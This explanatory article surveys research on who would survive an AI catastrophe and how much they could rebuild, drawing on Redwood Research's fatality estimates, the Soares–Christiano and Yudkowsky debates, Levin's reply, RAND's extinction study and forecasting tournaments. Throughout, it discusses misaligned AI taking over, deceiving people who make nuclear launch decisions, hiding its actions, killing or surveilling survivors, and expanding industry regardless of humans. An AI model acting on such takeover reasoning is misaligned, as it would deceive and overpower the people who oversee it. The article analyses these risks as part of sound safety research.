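# Who would survive an AI catastrophe, and what they could rebuild

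## What survival and recovery mean after an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused or carried out by AI, that kills a large share of humanity and breaks global industry but leaves some people alive. Much of the writing on AI risk is about how such an event might begin and how to prevent it. A smaller body of work bears on who would survive, what they would know and lack, and how much of the modern world they or their descendants could rebuild.

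Who survives, and what they have left to work with, depends heavily on what the AI did, such as launching nuclear missiles or releasing a pathogen. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, point out that a nuclear war would probably destroy cities in the targeted countries, whereas a pandemic would leave buildings and machines standing and might barely touch remote islands or the inland territories of uncontacted peoples. A farmer far from any target might survive the missiles but lose the harvest because smoke blocked the sunlight. After a pandemic, the few people still alive in a city might have full warehouses but nobody to run the waterworks.

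Such an AI might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, or people might deliberately use it to do harm. An AI takeover would occur if misaligned AI systems gained effectively all power over the world. A takeover could in principle kill very few people, and an AI could devastate the world without taking control of it.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

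Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper of October 2026, separate three outcomes that public debate often runs together:

- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse**: people may live on, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization.
- **Permanent human disempowerment**: people have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous and materially prosperous.

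These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. Extinction is the hardest to bring about. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

"Collapse" is a weaker claim than "irreversible collapse." It means the lasting failure of the food, water, power, transport and governing systems on which modern societies depend. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether collapse would lead directly to extinction, uses a working threshold under which nearly all of the world's critical systems produce little or nothing at the same time for more than six months. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no threshold, and they treat duration and permanence as separate matters. A society that has not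 recovered after three hundred years may still recover later. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible has to explain why recovery would remain impossible, and the length of the failure alone does not explain that.

People can survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. Suppose a pathogen leaves four hundred people alive, all on a small, remote island. They fish, keep gardens and raise children, and two centuries later their descendants still number a few hundred. The species has survived, but cities, states and industry have not come back. Baum and colleagues note that small island populations have lasted many generations in isolation, though they doubt that such a group could avoid a terminal disaster for thousands or millions of years. If the same four hundred people were on the coast of a continent, they would have land to spread into. Their prospects would be very different even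 though the death toll was the same, so mortality alone is a poor measure of how bad a catastrophe is.

Sienicki and Sienicki define *p* as the chance of an AI catastrophe and *Q* as the chance that humanity, given a catastrophe, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The chance of a catastrophe followed by at least one of those outcomes is *p* × (1 − *Q*). With made-up values of 10% for *p* and 70% for *Q*, it is 3%. Preventing catastrophes lowers *p*, while the survivors' numbers, knowledge and circumstances affect *Q*. They estimate neither quantity, and they warn against computing *Q* by multiplying separate chances of avoiding each outcome, because one cause can produce several of them. For example, an AI that killed most people might also keep control of the rest. The formula doesn't cover gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe, which needs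 its own term.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery means the return of a growing population with agriculture and states and, in a fuller sense, with industry. It does not have to reproduce the institutions or technologies of the 2020s. A claim that "humanity would recover" can be quite safe if it refers to agriculture but doubtful if it also includes industry.

Baum and colleagues outline several possible paths. Survivors might have neither agriculture nor industry, or agriculture alone. From either condition they might recover, stay as they are, or die out in a later catastrophe. Agriculture is important in this account because grain keeps and travels well, which makes it easy for rulers to tax and so helps states form. The return of industry is less certain. In a draft from 2019–2020, Rodriguez observes that farming began independently in several regions but the industrial revolution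 happened only once, so there is only one case from which to judge how readily it would happen again.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling paper on civilizations that collapse and recover, describes recovery more formally, using two quantities. The recovery fraction reflects how much of a civilization's knowledge, technology and resources survives the collapse, and the recovery delay reflects how long it takes to rebuild institutions and technology. People can influence both beforehand, for example by preparing "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge for those who will have to rebuild.

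### Who the survivors might be

Three kinds of survivors recur in the literature, though the borders between them blur.

Subsistence communities produce most of their own food by farming, herding, fishing or foraging. Rodriguez estimates that there are probably between one and two billion subsistence farmers today. They are among the world's poorest people, but Baum and colleagues suggest that they may be among the best off after a collapse because they never relied on the systems that failed.

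Sheltered groups are people who are in a bunker, sealed building, submarine or isolated station when the catastrophe strikes. Some of these places are refuges, designed or chosen so that their occupants would survive a global catastrophe and help with recovery. Others serve armies or governments and would save people mostly as a side effect. A well-stocked shelter may hold seeds, tools and books as well as food.

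Scattered survivors are people from cities and industrial countries who live through the catastrophe without planned protection. Most of them have never had to find their own food or water, but for a while they can live on what the dead left behind. Rodriguez borrows the term "grace period" from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the time in which survivors can eat leftover stocks while they learn to produce their own food. Rodriguez expects it to last between a year and a decade after a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and leaves infrastructure and climate intact.

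How far any of these people could get depends on their numbers, their skills and their geography.

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a given chance of lasting a given time. The number of survivors in each place matters more than the global total. Baum and colleagues stress that people have to be close enough to one another to have children together, so small bunkers far apart may contribute little to later generations even if they hold many people in total. The balance of ages and sexes also matters.

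Skills are harder to store than information. Many libraries hold instructions for purifying water and growing food, which would help survivors who reached them. But *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, as recognising a bicycle differs from being able to ride one. Practical knowledge like this exists in people. Rodriguez thinks recovery would be much harder once everyone who ran the old systems, or saw them running, has died.

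Geography determines whether crops will grow, whether there is room for a larger population, and how hard the catastrophe hit. Survivors' strength in one respect does not make up for a weakness in another. A submarine crew, for example, may know how to run a reactor but not how to raise crops.

### From death rates to numbers of people

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. The calculations below use 8 billion as a round figure.

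| Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion |
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Percentages are misleading when nearly everyone dies. In a world of 8 billion people, a death rate of 99.99% leaves about 800,000 survivors, while 99.9999% leaves about 8,000. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before counting any damage to infrastructure or climate. That is one researcher's judgement, offered as a first step, but it suggests that losses must be extreme before bare survival is in serious doubt, though recovery may be in doubt much earlier.

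The table does not show how likely each row is, and forecasts of that are guesswork. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts expected deaths after a takeover at about half of humanity, with a 25% chance of extinction.

### Whether the AI is still active

Research on recovery mostly concerns catastrophes that end, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. With AI, the cause of the disaster could still be operating while survivors try to plant their first crop.

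An AI could stop because people shut it down, or because the power stations and repair crews it depended on failed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, describes his team's conclusion that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity. These are the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human support. The last condition matters because the first attack would probably leave survivors, and to kill them the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. An AI that still needed human support might cause that collapse and then stop working.

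Once an AI stops, it does no new harm, but conditions for survivors won't necessarily improve. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a single action could set off failures that continue through existing dependencies without an AI directing them, and that switching off the source may leave earlier damage in place. Some damage could last a very long time, since the most potent greenhouse gases that Vermeer's team considered stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

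An active AI changes the problem more deeply, even if it isn't hostile. Redwood Research describes a possible AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive. Its industrial expansion boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere, but it houses people in a shelter. Those people would survive, but the AI would decide whether they ever farmed or built anything again, so their case belongs under disempowerment, no matter how many there were.

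If the AI does hunt survivors, this weakens one of the main reasons for optimism about human survival, which is that many separate groups are unlikely to all die out. Rodriguez gives a toy calculation in which 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. As Rodriguez acknowledges, this result depends on the groups' fates being independent. Independence is a fair approximation for droughts, storms and local epidemics, which strike some groups and spare others, but a bad one for a single adversary that searches for every group by the same methods. That would be correlated failure, the loss of many separate groups from one shared cause. In the limiting case, where whatever kills one group kills them all, the chance of extinction rises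 to 99%.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, or any event that came close to ending the modern world, so all the evidence is indirect. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that human extinction in general would require events that are either historically very improbable or without precedent, so any study of them faces deep uncertainty and methodological problems.

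Scenario analysis examines what an AI could do with particular means. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. This method can show whether a route to extinction is physically possible, but gives little indication of how probable it is.

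Population genetics helps estimate how few people can found a lasting population. Baum and colleagues cite research suggesting that bands of perhaps 70 people first colonised the Americas and Polynesia. Those founders presumably knew how to feed themselves, but many survivors of a modern collapse would not. Evidence on this problem comes from studies of lost technology, which record what small or isolated groups forgot and what happened to newcomers who lacked local knowledge.

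Crop and climate models estimate where food would still grow, but their results depend on disputed inputs. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, but also cites another team's work predicting less soot and milder effects.

Past societies have collapsed, and some never recovered, but these collapses were regional and other societies survived elsewhere. The much longer record of human survival is similarly limited as evidence. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, researchers have used it to put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000, but a critic has replied that the figure leaves out how those threats would interact with the fragilities of modern civilization.

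Much of the rest is informed judgement. Rodriguez spent five to ten hours on the section about whether people could live without modern food, water and power systems, drawing on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. By the time the draft on long-term recovery appeared, Rodriguez already thought lasting technological stagnation was somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

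## Whether a misaligned AI would leave anyone alive

If a misaligned AI took over and kept running, whether anyone was left to rebuild would depend on its reasons for killing or sparing people. Researchers disagree about what such an AI would gain by killing everyone, and about whether it would care enough about people to give up that gain. Most of them are considering a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A weaker AI might also manage to take over, and humans would be a greater threat to it.

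### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to people would have two reasons to kill them. The first is that living things contain energy it could use. The Sun has far more, but the AI could take both, and if it enclosed the Sun to capture its output, the Earth would freeze. The second is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. Soares expects that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

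Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied underneath that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of causing billions of deaths. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain comes from speed, because an AI that had to keep the Earth habitable would have to build more slowly. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

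If sparing humanity would take only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a faint preference about people could matter more to it than those resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to kill people for reasons other than indifference. The most likely reason is war between AIs. Sparing people might delay an AI by a few days, which would make almost no difference over the long run but could be fatal if it were fighting a rival of similar strength. A weak AI might also kill many people during the takeover, for example by carrying out threats to make the rest back down. Or an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

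Soares answered that the post was only about an AI that doesn't care at all, and conceded that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But Soares expects such an AI to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. Soares also doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because one of them would probably gain a decisive lead quickly. So the two agree more about an indifferent AI than the tone of the exchange suggests. They still disagree about whether an AI would end up caring about existing people, and neither had direct evidence about the motives of a superintelligence.

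### How Greenblatt reaches 50% and 25%

Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify these considerations in the 2025 Redwood Research notes on fatalities. The estimates all assume that a takeover has happened. Greenblatt counts some other fates as death, such as an AI rewiring people against their will until they are effectively someone else. Extinction means that the takeover leads to every human dying within 300 years. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the steps in the reasoning are more useful than the exact figures.

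Greenblatt considers three causes of death: industrial expansion, a wish to kill, and the takeover itself.

Industrial expansion is the most important consideration. AIs that rapidly built factories and power plants could wreck the environment and kill everyone unless they acted to prevent it. In a discussion below the notes, Greenblatt describes two ways they might do this. An AI could expand until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then continue expanding. This would probably take less than a month. It could also leave the Earth intact and grow in space, which would take longer, but probably less than a year. Greenblatt thinks either choice would reduce the resources a patient AI could eventually reach by around a billionth or less.

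Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept the delay, be racing other AIs, or never get round to such a minor task. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). The odds of survival improve a little because some AIs might care about people a good deal and others might not want to expand quickly. Greenblatt's final estimate is a 25% chance that the AI's expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

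The possibility that an AI would want to kill people adds less to the risk. Developers train AI on data that features people heavily, so training might give an AI preferences about humans in particular, and some of those could be hostile. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

The takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. Mass killing might help an AI win or stay in power, and failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. Weaker AIs have more to gain from killing because they are less sure of winning without it. Greenblatt guesses that, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

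The three chances of extinction, 15%, 4% and 5%, add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35). The expected death toll is therefore about 50% of people.

That is an average over very different outcomes, and half of it comes from worlds with no survivors. In worlds with survivors, an average of 65% of humanity is still alive, or about 5.2 billion of 8 billion people, most of them disempowered.

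After further argument, Greenblatt became "a bit less optimistic" and raised the estimated chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, with about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt found the comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small part of a country's population, moderately persuasive. Critics replied that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens, and that an AI could often gain power gradually without provoking anyone, as the AIs do for most of the *AI 2027* scenario. The possibility of a gradual takeover is a reason to doubt that an AI would start by killing people, but it doesn't make restraint more likely once the AI has won.

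### Whether a little concern would be enough

Greenblatt's figure for extinction depends heavily on that 85%. Part of the 85% comes from the possibility that an AI might come to care somewhat about people during training. The rest comes from trade, since someone else might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. The trading partner could be an alien civilization that the AI meets later, or a party that it never meets. Decision theorists call the second kind acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. When asked how much of the case rests on trade, Greenblatt said perhaps 60%, without much confidence, so a large part of it depends on trading partners that nobody has observed.

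Others doubt that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) compares the Earth's share of sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, with $77.18 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77.18 on request, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect more from an AI. The comparison shows that the small size of the sacrifice isn't reason enough to make it, but it doesn't rule out other reasons, such as the concern that leads rich people to give money to causes they care about.

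According to a reply to the Redwood Research notes, an AI with a slight preference for human survival would still choose a galaxy over human survival, and even a billionth of everything within reach might be an entire galaxy. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt had a different kind of concern in mind, in which the AI respects what existing creatures want. Most people wouldn't kill an alien species for its planet, even if they could think of a better use for the matter. Commenters disagreed about whether AIs would develop this kind of concern, and the question remains open.

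Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that one good preference would still lead to a good outcome when combined with all of an AI's other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to alter them. It might also digitise everyone's brain to save space, then leave the copies in a simulation. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

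So even if Greenblatt's probabilities are right, a little concern could lower the death toll without leaving anybody free to plant a field.

### Levin's case for nearly everyone or almost no one

The researcher John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an AI to kill either very few people or practically everyone.

Levin thinks an AI is unlikely to kill billions of people as a side effect while leaving billions more alive. It would have to care enough about humans to take power by a harder, nonlethal route, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them afterwards. Levin also argues that people would fight back. If they learned that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

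Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low in a pandemic, but once they are overwhelmed the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres may follow if it loses. If a superintelligence got past humanity's armies, hospitals and power grids, people would have very little left to protect them.

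Levin also thinks an AI would kill around half of humanity only if its abilities and intentions fell within a small range. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern, and most kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce that result. An AI that kept growing more capable would soon be able to kill humanity many times over. Levin adds that a rogue AI might not weigh the consequences rationally, and could attack people even at great risk to itself.

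Levin's overall estimates are:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like captivity;
- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people;
- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

These figures are not conditional on takeover, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's. Levin separately puts expected deaths given takeover at about 89%, against Greenblatt's 50%. Levin's figures are consistent if the first two outcomes always involve takeover and the third never does. Takeover then has a 37% chance, made up of a 29% chance that it kills nearly everyone and an 8% chance that it kills perhaps half of humanity on average. Expected deaths given takeover are then (29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 37, or about 89%.

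The airliner comparison is the weakest part of the case, as Levin half admits by calling it loose. Everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, whereas humanity is spread across every continent. The point about failing defences is more convincing, but it applies mainly to people who depend on them. A herder who has never had a hospital or a power grid loses little when they fail. To kill the herder too, an AI would need to hunt people down, release something that spread everywhere, or ruin the environment.

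Levin's three outcomes also omit a case that is very important for recovery, in which more than 99% of people die and the rest, perhaps tens of millions, are free. Levin presumably thinks this very unlikely, for the reasons above, but the argument about resistance hardly applies to people who were never aware of a threat.

### What forecasters expected

The best-known attempt to collect forecasts on this question is now mostly of historical interest. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts, argued about them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Others were experts, about 30 of them on AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median forecasts for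 AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament treated any population below 5,000 as extinct, a threshold slightly below Rodriguez's range for when extinction becomes more likely than not.

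The two groups disagreed widely about the danger, but dividing the lower rows by the upper ones for 2100 gives similar ratios, about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 people alive.

One of their main reasons was that remote people are hard to kill and not worth the effort. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have only some humans as rivals, and would have no more reason to track down people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Some forecasters replied that an AI could kill people without looking for them, for instance by lowering the oxygen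 in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) assessed the accuracy of these forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

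Some forecasters had given low numbers because they doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and these misses make that doubt look much less reasonable. The misses do less to weaken the point about the Sahara, because a mathematics medal has little to do with how hard it is to kill scattered people. The institute also found no significant link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

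Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a newer panel's answers from nine months apart. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, superforecasters raised their expectations for AI in 2040 by 0.39 of a level and experts raised theirs by 0.20. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert put the chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some people inside AI companies give far higher odds of human extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the odds at over 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

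### Safe only while harmless

If an AI ignores remote foragers because they can't threaten it, they may be safe only as long as that remains true. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* on AISafety.info, a website on AI risk run by specialists and volunteers, an AI would have this reason to leave remote people alone only if they didn't start to rebuild civilization.

Soares's worry about a second superintelligence suggests how far an AI might let survivors rebuild. Building one would take advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many trained people. Farmers, herders and even a small kingdom with iron tools and ox-drawn ploughs would be nowhere near that, so an AI that aimed only to prevent rivals might tolerate them for centuries. But the limit could come much earlier, and survivors might not know where it was until someone crossed it. A cautious AI might destroy the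 first power station or radio transmitter, because people would be easier to stop early than late.

An AI could also enforce the limit without killing anyone. Soares thought extermination would be easier than monitoring clever people who were trying to evade surveillance. A commenter on his post replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that this wouldn't take many resources compared with keeping the human fed. If so, an AI with a slight concern for people could let them live but stop them from building industry. They might recover agriculture and perhaps even states, but they couldn't recover in the fuller sense while the AI remained in control.

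The danger to harmless people also changes as an AI grows stronger. A weak AI has good reason to kill people who can fight back, but little reason to chase foragers. A very powerful one has little to fear from anybody. Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using less than a trillionth of its resources. But a very powerful AI's industry could also make the planet uninhabitable for everyone, including harmless people.

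AISafety.info replies to the argument about remote survivors mainly by arguing that an expanding AI economy would stop only when it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system, whereas a nuclear explosion has a blast radius and antibodies can limit a pandemic. Long before then, the AI economy might cover the land with data centres and power plants and scorch it with waste heat, take all the sunlight, or cool the Earth close to absolute zero because computers run more efficiently in the cold. Any of these could kill people in the Sahara even if the AI didn't know they were there.

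The reply is convincing about where unlimited expansion would lead, but less so about how soon. A community might live undisturbed for years or generations before the factories reached it, or the climate might become unlivable within months. The reply also depends on the AI wanting to keep expanding and being able to run its industry without human workers. The second assumption is close to one of the four conditions that Vermeer's team at RAND set for extermination.

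AISafety.info allows that some people might survive a misaligned AI. The AI might care about people slightly, perhaps because of a deal, or people might stop it partway through its takeover. Survivors would have better prospects for rebuilding in the second case because no AI would be left to decide how far they could go, though billions of people might be dead and the power stations wrecked.

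## How the course of the catastrophe decides who survives

Who survives an AI catastrophe would depend on the kind of catastrophe and on where and how people live. A sealed door can keep out a virus but won't help if the harvest fails. A farmer who has never needed electricity could cope with the loss of the power grid, but might die in a nuclear attack if he lives beside a missile base.

To be alive several years later, a person would have to pass three tests. They would have to survive the first harm, such as a disease, an explosion or a blackout (escape); get food, water and warmth without the factories, fuel and transport that used to provide them (supply); and avoid being hunted down (pursuit). Most catastrophes would make one of these tests very hard and another easier.

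Subsistence communities do well on supply because they already produce most of their own food. Sheltered groups do well on escape, but a shelter only postpones the supply problem unless they can grow food when they come out. Scattered survivors have no special advantage on either, and most would survive through luck, such as a rare immunity or a trip away from home. But there could be many of them, because they would come from cities and industrial economies, where most people live.

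A group can have poor odds per person and still make up most of the survivors. As an invented example, suppose a pandemic spares 1% of 7 billion well-connected people, and a fifth of those 70 million manage to feed themselves. That leaves 14 million. Suppose also that 10 million people live in remote places, 60% of them never catch the disease, and 90% of those carry on much as before. That leaves 5.4 million, so the safest people would be a minority of the survivors.

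### The RAND extinction study

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the study that Vermeer summarised in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They ignored any outcome that left survivors. They hypothesised that no conclusive extinction scenario exists, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

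The hypothesis held up better in some of the study's three scenarios than in others. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They considered deliberately heating the planet "a true extinction threat", but were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

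In all three scenarios, the authors thought extinction was plausible only if someone was trying to cause it. That conclusion doesn't extend to routes they left out. For example, an AI could kill everyone without trying to if its factories and power plants ruined the planet, as in some of Greenblatt's cases.

The team thought an exterminating AI would need four things. Two of them, control of key physical systems and the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, would largely determine how many people escaped the first attack. The other two, the goal of extinction and the ability to run without human maintainers, matter most for pursuing survivors, which an AI couldn't do without power.

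### A pandemic

A pathogen spreads along the routes people travel, so isolation is the best protection against it. Medicine and luck would save some people too.

Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and suggests that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the survivors could be thinly scattered or living together in communities. If the disease reached everywhere and spared people only by chance, a city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors, a town of 10,000 would have about one, and most villages would have none. The same 800,000 could instead be the inhabitants of 160 islands, each with 5,000 people who had closed their harbours in time and still had their families, boats and gardens.

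The RAND team saw isolation as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but that communities would cut themselves off, so an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Vermeer calls this isolation inevitable, which assumes that people get a warning. If a disease spread widely before anyone fell ill, a town that planned to close its roads would do so too late. People who were already cut off, such as islanders between supply ships or the winter crew of a polar station, would be much more likely to survive.

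Survivors would find supplies more easily than after most catastrophes. Suppose a city's shops and warehouses hold ten days of food for everyone. If 99% of the residents die, the same stock would last the rest about 1,000 days, apart from whatever spoils. Subsistence farmers would lose relatives and workers but keep their fields.

An AI might fail to pursue the survivors because its attack had killed too many of the people it relied on. RAND researchers concluded that the infrastructure AI depends on today would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Survivors would lose this protection if robots could mine, make repairs and run power stations.

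### Nuclear war

The world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would survive. There are too many people in too many places to target them all directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and the warheads could not contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation.

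RAND researchers considered three ways AI might lead to such a war. A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control without authority. Who survives could depend on which of these happens. Leaders deceived by an AI would probably follow their existing war plans, which target enemy states, so much of Africa, South America and Oceania might escape direct attack. An AI that controlled the weapons itself could choose targets to leave as few survivors as possible.

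Nuclear war is unusually dangerous for subsistence communities because smoke could ruin harvests far from any target, taking away the food supply that normally gives these communities their advantage. Sheltered groups with several years of food would be better off, unless their shelter was a target, as many military and government bunkers would be. Among scattered survivors, those in industrial countries outside the war would be best off, since ports, factories and governments there might still work.

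### Failure of power and supply networks

An AI could also cause a catastrophe by shutting down the systems that keep people alive. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response.

Apart from people such as hospital patients on life support, almost everyone would survive the first day of such an attack. Most deaths would come later, as water pumps and treatment plants stopped and deliveries of food and fuel ran out. A city with ten days of food would have to share it among all its residents, so survivors would not have the large leftover supplies that they would have after a pandemic.

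But nearly all the engineers and operators would still be alive at first, unlike after a pandemic. Whether the failure became a full catastrophe would depend on whether they could restore essential services before hunger and disorder scattered or killed them.

Subsistence communities would have the clearest advantage here, especially those that buy little fertiliser, seed or fuel. Sheltered groups could wait out the worst months and leave whenever they chose, because nothing outside would be poisonous, but hungry neighbours could also get into the shelters. Scattered survivors would probably do better starting in a small town among farms than in a large city.

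### Heating or industrial transformation of the planet

Vermeer's team didn't consider ordinary climate change an extinction threat, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to wherever remained habitable, including the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. These gases persist so long that a shelter's stores would run out well before the climate recovered, so survivors would need a shelter that could produce its own food and power indefinitely.

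Less extreme heating would still be hard on subsistence communities, because much of what they know is specific to the soils, seasons and animals of one place. Someone who grows rice in a river delta would have a great deal to relearn if they moved to Siberia. Scattered survivors who already lived at high latitudes might do better, particularly if some ships and trains were still running.

An AI's industrial expansion could make remoteness a disadvantage. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI called Consensus-1 fills its industrial zones, then spends about three months building around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Sparsely populated land is convenient to build on, so herders there might lose their land before any city was demolished.

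*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots become the main producers and consumers, and people lose their economic and political power. Farmland is lost first, because solar panels become more profitable than crops. Most people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy, though nobody set out to kill them. In that scenario, people growing food on steep or stony land that machines had no use for might survive longest, unless pollution reached them.

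### Whether hiding helps

If an AI wanted every human dead, people who escaped its first attack would have to hide or defend themselves. The RAND researchers thought a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that one reached people another had missed. They also expected the survivors to be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so a later natural disaster might kill a group the AI had never found.

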